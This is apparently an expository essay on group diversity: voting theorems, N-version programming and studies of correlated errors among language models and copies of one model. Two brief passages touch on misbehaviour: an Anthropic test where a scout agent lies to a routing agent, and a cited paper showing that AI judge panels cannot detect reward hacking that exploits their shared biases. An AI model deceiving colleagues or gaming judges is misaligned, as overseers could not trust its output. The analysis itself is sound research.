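The ring models are used to study whom to put on a team. Philosophers of science have studied the related question of how many researchers in a field should work on each approach. If everyone works on the most promising approach, nobody will be working on an alternative that might turn out to be right.

Philip Kitcher argued in 1993, as Grim and colleagues summarize him, that scientists trying to advance their own careers may give a properly structured community its best chance of finding the truth. For example, suppose ten scientists have a 60 percent chance of solving a problem if they all use the favored approach. If only eight use it, the chance is still 58 percent, and the other two have an independent 20 percent chance with a rival approach. The chance that at least one approach works is then 66 percent. If the members of a successful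 group share the credit equally, each of the eight can expect about 7 percent of it and each of the two 10 percent. An ambitious scientist therefore has a reason to work on the approach that is less likely to succeed.

Agents have no careers, so this incentive disappears unless somebody recreates it. A developer could assign the approaches, but would have to know which ones deserve attention. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, try to avoid needing to know this by having lead agents compete for computing power. The lead agents write proposals, a panel of AI judges scores them, and a human sets the budget and the broad topic. Some lead agents are told to propose risky work, others to extend promising results, and others to try to refute what the rest have found.

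In Asaria and colleagues' system, a "lab" is a group of lead agents. When a human asked the system for better ways to pretrain language models, much of the work still converged on one idea, building a model out of a smaller trained one. One lab reported that this reached the same quality with about 30 percent less computing power. Several labs that had never exchanged messages tested the underlying claim and came to different conclusions, which exposed an uncertainty that a single lab would have missed. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with an unorganized group that has the same budget, so it is unclear how much the competition between labs contributed.

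Communication also affects how long a group keeps exploring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* describes a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which ten simulated scientists choose between an established method and a new one that is in fact better. They start with random beliefs, use whichever method they think is better, and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. A ring in which each scientist heard from only two others found the better method most reliably, but also most slowly. The group in which everyone shared results with everyone else was less reliable.

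If everyone shares all their results, a few unlucky early ones can lead the whole group to abandon the new method. Nobody then gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. In the ring, bad results spread slowly, so somebody is likely to be still using the new method when better results arrive.

All of Zollman's scientists reason in the same way, which suggests that identical reasoners can stay usefully different if they see different evidence for long enough. Developers can arrange this for copies of a model by limiting what the copies share. Limiting communication makes the most sense when single results are unreliable. In the puzzle experiment of Park, Kontonis and colleagues, sharing made a team as effective as a group four times its size working independently, but the agents had a clear measure of progress and were less likely to abandon a good approach because of bad luck.

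Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon placed their simulated scientists on a landscape instead of in a network. Each square of a grid represents an approach, and its height represents the value of what scientists can learn there. Scientists look at the eight squares around them. Followers build on what others have found, while mavericks avoid squares that others have already visited. In models of this kind, much of a group's progress comes from mavericks, but the designers disagree about when a mix of mavericks and followers does better. Johanna Thoma criticized the model in 2015 and proposed one in which scientists can learn about distant approaches and move to them. Her version also supports dividing up the work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Philosophy*. This matters for language models because a copy has learned about many distant approaches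 in training and can take one up as soon as someone suggests it.

In other landscape models, groups can also benefit when their members don't all copy the best known solution. The philosopher J. Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, found that a group can do better if each member instead switches to a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that it helps to spread members with different abilities throughout a network, but that in the long run members with similar knowledge should stay close together so that the different bodies of knowledge don't blend into one.

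These are all simulations, and their results depend on the shape of the landscape, which for a real research field nobody knows.

### Experiments with people

Experiments on collective intelligence, a group's general ability to do well on many kinds of task, concern how people work together more than how differently they think. Anita Woolley, Thomas Malone and colleagues gave groups several tasks and reported that those that did well on one tended to do well on others. They linked better performance to members who were good at reading other people's emotions and who took turns speaking more equally. Groups with no women did worse on such tests, according to Good Authority's *Diversity isn't just about justice*.

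Later researchers have disputed these findings. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, for example, found that members' individual intelligence explained most of the differences between groups, and found no advantage for groups with more women. Even if Woolley and colleagues are right, emotional sensitivity and equal speaking time would help members use each other's ideas rather than give the group more varied ones.

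In a 2007 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies, Sujin and Irwin Horwitz reported that teams performed better on average when they had more task-related diversity, such as differences in training and professional experience. They found no significant relationship between demographic diversity and performance. This fits the idea that teams benefit from varied knowledge, and that demographic differences help only if they come with differences in knowledge. However, *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (2024) notes that studies of people have found both positive and negative effects of diversity.

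It is also hard to tell why mixed and uniform groups perform differently. Apfelbaum, Phillips and Richeson point out in *Should We Be Explaining the Effects of Homogeneity?* that researchers usually attribute the difference to diversity alone. It could equally arise because people think less carefully when they are surrounded by people like themselves. If so, adding one outsider might bring most of the benefit, and a wide range of outsiders might add little more.

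### Scattered facts

Differences in what members know help a group only if the members share what they know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the deciding facts are scattered among the members. Suppose four managers have to choose between two candidates. All four know of four strengths of candidate A and two of candidate B, and each also knows of one strength of B that the others don't. If they vote without sharing what they know, A wins unanimously, because each manager knows of four strengths of A and only three of B, although together they know of six strengths of B.

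In studies of people, discussion often fails to solve this problem, although it should. Groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows, and members who know something the others don't either keep quiet or give up once the others seem to agree.

Anthropic's test of groups of four agents, described earlier, used tasks of this kind. Mythos 5 did well, but groups running other models succeeded only 17 to 36 percent of the time. The right option needed at least three of the four votes, so agents voting by coin toss would have succeeded 31 percent of the time. For most of the models, the group did about as badly as guessing or worse, on questions that one member with all the facts could have answered easily.

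Making agents more open to what a single colleague says would help here, but it would also make them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of whom lied some of the time. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have found the liar by comparing them. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. An agent that distrusts any report the others don't confirm is safe from the liar, but it will also ignore a colleague who alone knows something decisive. If all members listed their facts before anyone stated a preference, they might withhold less, but they would still have to judge whom to believe.

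### When differences are worth their cost

Suppose the best available solver can solve 70 percent of a set of problems, and someone who can solve 50 percent joins. If the newcomer can solve only problems the first solver can already solve, the pair still solves 70 percent. If the two succeed independently, the pair solves 85 percent. If the newcomer can solve everything that defeats the first solver, the pair solves 100 percent. The newcomer scores 50 percent in all three cases. An exact copy of the first solver would add nothing, even though it scores 70 percent.

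These figures assume that the pair can tell which answer is right. The ring models assume this too. Every solver sees the true value of each point, so a bad suggestion does no harm. Checkable tasks come close to meeting this assumption. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them. On other tasks, a group with more ideas also has more wrong ideas to choose from. *The more the merrier?* (2018) found that large groups may be a disadvantage on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

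The members of the random teams on the ring were also almost as able as the best solvers, since even the worst solver scored only three points less than the best. The gap is much wider on many real problems. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) reviews earlier research which found that diversity matters more than individual ability when a group estimates a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. A hundred people who have never studied calculus will not find a proof in analysis just because they think differently from one another. Variety also only wastes effort when one known method reliably works, because everyone should then use that method.

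The models of group problem solving leave out communication, which can be the biggest drawback of a diverse team. Hong and Page suggest that people who represent a problem in the same way but search for solutions differently would understand each other easily and still explore widely. Copies of one AI model represent problems in much the same way because they share the same training, which probably also gave them many of the same search habits.

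## Why adding voters removes only the errors they do not share

The solvers in the ring models can always see which solution is best. A group that cannot see this often votes instead, and how much the vote helps depends on whether the voters make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The best-known argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As Kohli explains in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), it assumes that every voter is more likely to be right than wrong and votes independently of the others. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100 percent as the group grows.

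Suppose each voter independently answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time. In a group of three, all three are right in 34 percent of cases and exactly two in 44 percent, so the majority is right 78 percent of the time. With nine voters, the majority is right 90 percent of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single member of the group. If nine independent voters are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 27 percent of the time. Adding weaker voters can lower accuracy even when they are better than chance. If someone who is right 90 percent of the time votes with two people who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time.

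Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the nine voters with 70 percent accuracy all learned the same rule for half of the cases. They always give the same answer on those cases, so together they are right 70 percent of the time, just as one voter would be. On the other half they still vote independently and their majority is right 90 percent of the time, which makes 80 percent overall. With a million voters, the majority would be right on practically all of the second half but still only 70 percent of the first, so adding voters cannot raise overall accuracy above 85 percent.

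### Averages and effective votes

Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, and their errors average out to zero over many such estimates. Each person's error has variance σ² (its average squared size), and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The error of the group's average then has the variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding people shrinks the second term but not the first. If a typical individual error is 10 and ρ is 0.4, a group of ten has a typical error of 6.8, and even a group of a million can't get below 6.3.

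The effective number of votes expresses the same result as a number of people. It is the number of fully independent estimators whose average would have the same variance:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.4, ten people are worth about 2.2 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here. Kohli used this formula to estimate that a panel of nine AI judges had about two effective votes.

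The effective number of votes doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. In the example with the shared rule, the correlation is 0.5, so the nine voters have 1.8 effective votes. Yet their majority vote is 80 percent accurate, slightly more than that of three independent voters.

### Average error minus diversity

For any single set of estimates, there is an exact relation between the group's error and its members' differences. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby derived it for groups of neural networks in 1995, and Page made it popular as the diversity prediction theorem:

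squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average. Suppose the true value is 50 and three people guess 42, 54 and 60. Their average is 52, so the group's squared error is 4. The members' squared errors are 64, 16 and 100, which average 60. The diversity of their estimates is 56.

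Now suppose three people who are more alike guess 54, 57 and 60. They are slightly more accurate individually, with an average squared error of 55, but their diversity is only 6. The group's squared error is therefore 49, and its average is off by 7 instead of 2.

More diversity doesn't always make a group more accurate, because individual errors can grow by more than the diversity does. If the person who guessed 60 in the first group had guessed 90, diversity would have risen from 56 to 416, but the average squared error would have risen from 60 to 560. The group would have been off by 12 instead of 2.

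A group can measure its diversity, but not its error, without knowing the truth. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for panels of AI judges that score answers. If every judge gives long answers ten points too many, the scores are the same as if long answers really were ten points better. Disagreement between judges reveals only the part of their errors that averaging already reduces. Finding the shared part requires comparing the scores with evidence from outside the panel.

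### What a vote among copies finds

Copies of a model that receive the same question in the same context are independent draws from one distribution of answers. In a sense, this is the independence that the jury theorem requires, but a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that distribution. As the number of copies grows, the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is right.

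Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a hard question 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. If a hundred copies vote, the chance that the correct answer gets the most votes falls to about 1 percent.

The outcome depends on how concentrated the mistakes are. If the other 70 percent were spread evenly over 20 different wrong answers, each would get 3.5 percent, and the correct answer would win easily with 30 percent. Voting therefore works well against slips, which vary from copy to copy, but poorly against a misconception that most copies act on.

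The same copies do far better when someone can reliably test each answer and keep one that passes, because the group then succeeds if even one copy is right. Each draw misses the correct answer 70 percent of the time, so the chance that ten draws all miss it is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3 percent. Ten copies with a reliable check therefore succeed about 97 percent of the time on a question where a large vote nearly always fails.

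Over many questions, voting may still bring a small gain. Suppose a test has 70 questions that the model gets right 80 percent of the time and 30 questions like the hard one. One copy scores 65 percent on average. A very large vote scores 70 percent, because it gets all the questions in the first group right and all those in the second group wrong. Ten copies with a check score 99 percent.

However, the check has to be good. If it passes a random 10 percent of wrong answers to the hard question, the first answer to pass is correct 81 percent of the time. If it always passes the popular wrong answer and rejects the others, that figure falls to 37.5 percent, and drawing more answers doesn't help. Another copy of the same model could easily make this second kind of error.

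Drawing more answers can even do harm if the group picks the one with the highest score, because that answer may also have the most inflated score. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper bound on the average inflation for errors without extreme outliers. Apart from a constant offset, the bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises it by a factor of about 1.7. The errors that matter are those that remain after averaging, which in a large panel are mostly the shared ones.

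### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers studied shared errors decades before language models existed. They already installed spare components to protect critical systems against hardware failures. But running identical copies of a program gives no guarantee against mistakes in the program, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). A mistake that makes one copy fail makes every copy fail on the same input.

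N-version programming was an attempt to solve this problem. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority determines the output. If three versions fail independently, each once in 1,000 runs, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 ran on the same million tests.

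The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together, and on two of those tests, eight did. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 tests with two or more failures.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, one task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't think unclear instructions had caused any of the common faults. In their preliminary analysis, all of these faults occurred at both universities.

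### How difficulty alone produces joint failures

Programmers don't need to have had the same teachers to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine picking programs at random from everything that a population of programmers would write. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is then

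(average of θ)² + variance of θ

Programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true. Suppose 90 percent of inputs never cause a failure and the other 10 percent each defeat half of all programs. Each program then fails 5 percent of the time on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.25 percent of the time, but they actually do so 2.5 percent of the time, ten times as often.

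Copies of a model fit this theory better than programmers do, because they really are random draws from one population. For copies, θ(x) is the chance that the model gets question x wrong. The copies' errors are independent on any one question but correlated across a set of questions, because some questions are harder for the model than others.

Eckhardt and Lee also showed that as more versions are added, the majority's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the population of programs fails. In one of their hypothetical examples, 17 versions are needed for a failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. In another, 60 percent of programs fail on certain inputs, and adding versions makes the system less reliable.

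### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected Knight and Leveson's test. They argued that it used amateurs and a casual process with too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They found no sign that the critics had tested for independence in the experiment that supposedly contradicted theirs. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics later analyzed 20 other programs and also concluded that failures were not independent.

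The critics were right, however, that N-version programming could still be useful. According to the reply, the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and the average group of three failed about 40 times. Voting thus removed more than 90 percent of the failures, but if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed only about once. Littlewood and colleagues add that the results varied a lot, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

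Engineers can also make programs differ on purpose. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to versions that teams develop by different methods, and finds that this makes joint failures less likely. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that a system with such forced diversity can in theory do better than it would if its versions failed independently. For example, if one method fails only on inputs that the other handles perfectly, the two never fail together. Small changes probably aren't enough. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analyzed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not have prevented many of the joint failures.

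Even identical copies of a program can sometimes avoid failing together if their states or inputs differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues describe Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software and kept working through 82 percent of software failures, because the copies were often in different states when a problem arose. In another experiment, researchers slightly changed inputs that had made some of Knight and Leveson's programs fail. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99 percent, depending on the fault. Giving copies of a language model different contexts might also help them avoid shared mistakes, but the benefit would presumably vary widely from one mistake to another.

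### The experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents, using the same specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 preliminary tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of the million main tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points when they should have found the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same circle.

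Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful, but more than half of all failures by single programs came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and is easily outvoted by two good ones. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members failed on the same tests. A vote of all 48 programs would have removed even these failures, because 27 of the programs never failed.

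Adding voters can therefore remove an error that many members share, as long as those members remain a minority. If a developer had instead taken all 48 programs from one model that usually makes the geometrical mistake, the mistake would have won the vote.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of programs written by different models with groups written by the same model on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs by different models achieved 44 percent of the improvement expected if their errors were independent. Voting among five programs by the same model achieved 24 percent. Using different prompts made almost no difference. The calculation of the expected improvement treats all tests of a program as equally hard, so varying difficulty explains part of the shortfall,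 as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts, but it doesn't explain why mixed groups did better.

### When every member is wrong

The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every member of a group gets wrong. It limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the members' answers. If all members are wrong on 5 percent of questions, neither a vote nor a perfect check can raise the group's accuracy above 95 percent, as Chen points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026). A group can exceed this limit only by producing an answer that no member gave, for example by combining correct parts of several wrong solutions.

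Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, but this average doesn't determine the all-wrong rate. The table shows which members of two groups are wrong on four questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, every member is wrong on half of the questions, and every pair is wrong together on one question in four, as often as chance would produce. All the pairwise correlations are therefore zero. Yet the all-wrong rate is 25 percent in the first group and zero in the second. With a perfect check, the first group would get three questions right and the second would get all four. With a majority vote, the first would still get three right, but the second would get only one.

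In large groups, estimates based on the average correlation between members' errors often understate the all-wrong rate. Chen explains this with a model in which every member gets a few questions wrong and members err independently on the rest. Suppose these shared failures make up 5 percent of questions, and each member gets 20 percent of the others wrong. The correlation between two members is only 0.17, and ten members have four effective votes, so the group looks fairly diverse. But adding members can't bring the all-wrong rate below 5 percent. A common statistical model fitted to the same correlation would predict that the rate approaches zero as the group grows.

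Chen found that 67 language models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems is a small number, and some of them might have a wrong answer in the key, which would also make every language model appear to fail.

How often every model is wrong also depends on the form of the question. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, each question got a correct answer from at least one model. Without the answer options, all the models failed on 10 of the 79. Some of the difference is probably luck, because when dozens of models choose between a few options, at least one will often guess correctly. A group gains nothing from such a guess unless it can identify the right answer.

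## How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers test how many of a model's mistakes a vote can remove by asking it the same question many times and measuring how accuracy changes as more answers are counted.

### Votes among copies of one model

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyzed 256 answers by a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27 percent of the time. Choosing the most common of about 64 answers raised this to 45 percent, and adding more answers hardly changed it. Yet at least one of the 256 answers was right on 88 percent of the problems. So on more than two problems in five, the model gave the correct answer at least once but gave some wrong answer more often.

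The vote still did better than a strict majority rule would have. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems. On another 25 percent, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

Stronger models have less to gain from voting because their accuracy is already higher. On grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 77 to 87 percent and that of Llama 3 70B from 93 to 97 percent. When each model answered every problem 10,000 times, at least one of its answers was right for practically every problem.

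*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. The six strongest gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95 percent of the questions. Voting among the five answers improved accuracy over the first answer by less than two percentage points. GPT-5's score rose from 97.3 to 99.0 percent, which removed 18 of about 28 errors. However, GPT-5 scored 98.8 percent in a separate run with one answer per question, so much of the gain may reflect an unusually poor set of first answers.

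In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can use the same weights to answer immediately or to write out its reasoning first. Each version answered every question eight times. One of the five tests, GPQA Diamond, has graduate-level science questions with four options each. If a model picked among the three wrong options at random, two wrong answers would match 33 percent of the time. The smaller model's wrong answers matched 65 percent of the time without reasoning and 77 percent with it. On competition mathematics, where a wrong answer can be any number or expression, the figures were 38 and 51 percent.

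Reasoning raised the rate in all ten combinations of test and model size. The rate also rose on questions that the model repeatedly got wrong both with and without reasoning, in all nine combinations with enough such questions. The increase was therefore not just due to a reasoning model failing on different, harder questions.

A reasoning model therefore makes fewer mistakes but repeats them more consistently. For voting, the two effects roughly cancel out. On the mathematics problems, a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models with reasoning and for models without it. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that the model seemed confident about. In 280 combinations of method, model and test, this never reliably beat a plain vote.

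Repeated mistakes also make agreement a poor sign of accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, who gathered 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. On 28 percent of the questions, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result, even though they had written their own prompts. GPT-4.1 doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, and newer models get far more of these questions right, so the 48 percent figure doesn't represent a current error rate.

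Some of this confidence came from the order in which the options were listed. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56 percent of them.

Copies can agree this strongly without influencing each other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, simulated copies that answer independently but share a preference for particular wrong answers to each question. The simulation reproduced nearly all of the observed agreement on wrong answers for five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, it reproduced 81 to 93 percent on GPQA and 59 to 78 percent on a mathematics competition. The rest may come from how the data were collected, since all the answers in one participant's run shared a prompt that other participants didn't use.

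### What temperature changes

Raising the temperature within the range developers normally use seems to do little to break up a mistaken consensus. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) had several copies of one Qwen model diagnose medical cases. The errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.69 at the same temperature and 0.68 at different temperatures, a difference well within the margin of error.

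In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) varied the temperature of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, choosing each answer by a vote among eight attempts. Single runs at temperatures of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 solved 38, 40 and 37 problems. At 1.0, 21 runs solved an average of 39.3 problems, but individual runs ranged from 34 to 42, so the differences between temperatures could easily be chance.

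Nitarach concludes that a temperature of 1.0 already makes the attempts' errors independent, because the estimated correlation was negative in all 19 cases where it could be computed. The negative values are an artifact of the formula, which gives exactly −1/(N − 1) for any single problem on which some of N attempts are right and others are wrong, whatever the wrong answers are. With eight attempts, that is always −0.14. The competition's hosts found that 20 attempts by this model included a correct answer on about 45 or 46 problems. That is six more than a vote among eight attempts solved on average, although some of the difference comes from having more attempts.

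### Agreement between different models

A developer can also ask different models, hoping they will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

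When both models in a pair answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 percent and about 13 percent. Almost every pair agreed more often than expected by chance.

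Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm, with other features held constant. Sharing a base architecture raised agreement by about 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Some similarities had no obvious explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

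More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. Leading models may be becoming more alike, but the pattern could also come from the questions they still get wrong. Those probably include a larger share of trick questions and faulty answer keys than the questions weaker models miss. Two excellent models could then agree more often when wrong without having become more similar.

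Copies of one model still share far more errors than different models do. In one of Chen's experiments, the correlation was 0.80 between answers from the same model and 0.42 between models of similar accuracy. By the formula for effective votes, no number of copies would be worth more than 1.25 independent voters, while a large group of different models could be worth up to about 2.4. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies forecasting events, which made ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2 percent of the time.

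### What mixed groups gain

Chen found that 5.2 percent of mathematics problems were answered wrongly by every one of 67 models, so choosing among their answers could score at most 94.8 percent. The best model scored 83.6 percent alone, which leaves a possible gain of 11.2 points. In a smaller test, 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 hard programming problems, or 7.9 percent. A group of 15 models, including several leading ones, all failed on 3.3 percent of a set of fairly easy questions and 3.0 percent of a harder set. Each of these failure rates is based on at most 17 questions that every model got wrong.

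Estimates based on the average correlation between pairs of models understate how often the models in a group all get the same problem wrong, and the error increases with group size. On the mathematics problems, the estimate was accurate for two models, but for all 67 the true rate was about 2.5 times the estimate, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 3.4. A developer who measures only pairs will therefore overestimate how much a large group can gain.

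Most groups score well below their ceiling anyway. Chen trained several routers, programs that choose which model should answer each question, and the best achieved 9 percent of the possible gain. Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 2 points below the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points below on the harder ones. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a vote among three models beat the best of the three in 10, 5 and 0.6 percent of groups on three tests. Yet in every group, another member correctly answered some question that the best one got wrong.

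Mixed groups look better when their members are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the best of the three, and the mixed groups scored 2.7 points higher on average. On a mathematics test where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent right, while a vote of all 15 got 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

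That last figure probably measures something different from the 60 percent on Helm, so it may not be as much worse as it sounds. Manrique and colleagues appear to have calculated the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If only two models fail, this share is at least 50 percent, even if they choose different options.

Manrique and colleagues blame the vote's poor result on correlated errors. Unequal ability also contributed, since the weakest model scored only 57.7 percent and its vote counted as much as the best model's. But the average model scored about 75 percent, and a majority vote of 15 independent models with that accuracy would score about 98 percent. The actual vote achieved less than half of that improvement, so the models clearly failed on many of the same questions. Manrique and colleagues also report that models group by ability rather than by company.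 This result comes partly from their method, which counts all matching answers, including correct ones, so two models that are usually right will look similar even if their errors differ.

### Shared errors in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. An error was the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were.

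Spiro compares this with the correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found typical of human forecasters, and calls the models a single oracle with noise. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody can fully predict such events. Two forecasters who say 50 percent every time because they don't know the future will have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a misconception, since both are off by 50 percentage points in the same direction on every question. A fair comparison would calculate the correlation for individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions. However, the human crowd on Metaculus was much more accurate than any of the three models, so the models were missing something that people could know.

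### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Language models may get the same questions wrong simply because those questions are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts for programs. If so, their shared errors are not evidence that they work out their answers in similar ways.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tested this explanation with the results of 395 models on 27,842 questions. Before any adjustment for difficulty, the typical pair had an agreement of 0.498 on a scale called CAPA, where 0 is the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy alone. Zinner then used a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, the typical correlation between two models was −0.018. The two figures use different scales,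 so the difference between them doesn't measure the size of the drop, but the second is close enough to zero to show that very little correlation remained. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) applied a similar adjustment to data from Helm and Hugging Face, where question difficulty also accounted for much of the apparent correlation.

This adjustment treats difficulty as a property of the question, but estimates it from the same models whose errors it is meant to explain. If every model has learned the same false claim, every question about that claim will look hard. For the readers who all learned to write "accomodation", the adjustment would count the word as difficult and find no remaining correlation between their errors. The method can find errors that some models share and others don't, but it can't distinguish an error common to all of them from a hard question. Human experts'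 results on the same questions would help to tell the two apart.

In some tests, a correlation remains after the adjustment. Zinner gave 1,500 new questions to ten models and found a small adjusted correlation of 0.068 between models from different developers, with a plausible range of 0.039 to 0.093.

Other tests compare the models' wrong answers, since a question can be hard without leading every model to the same mistake. Ding found 14 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, and on 10 of them the two chose the same wrong option. About 5 matches would be expected from how often each model chose each letter. This baseline accounts for a model's preference for certain letters, but like the random baseline of Kim and colleagues, it assumes that no wrong option is especially tempting in itself. Exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, so some of the agreement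 on multiple-choice tests probably comes from the questions.

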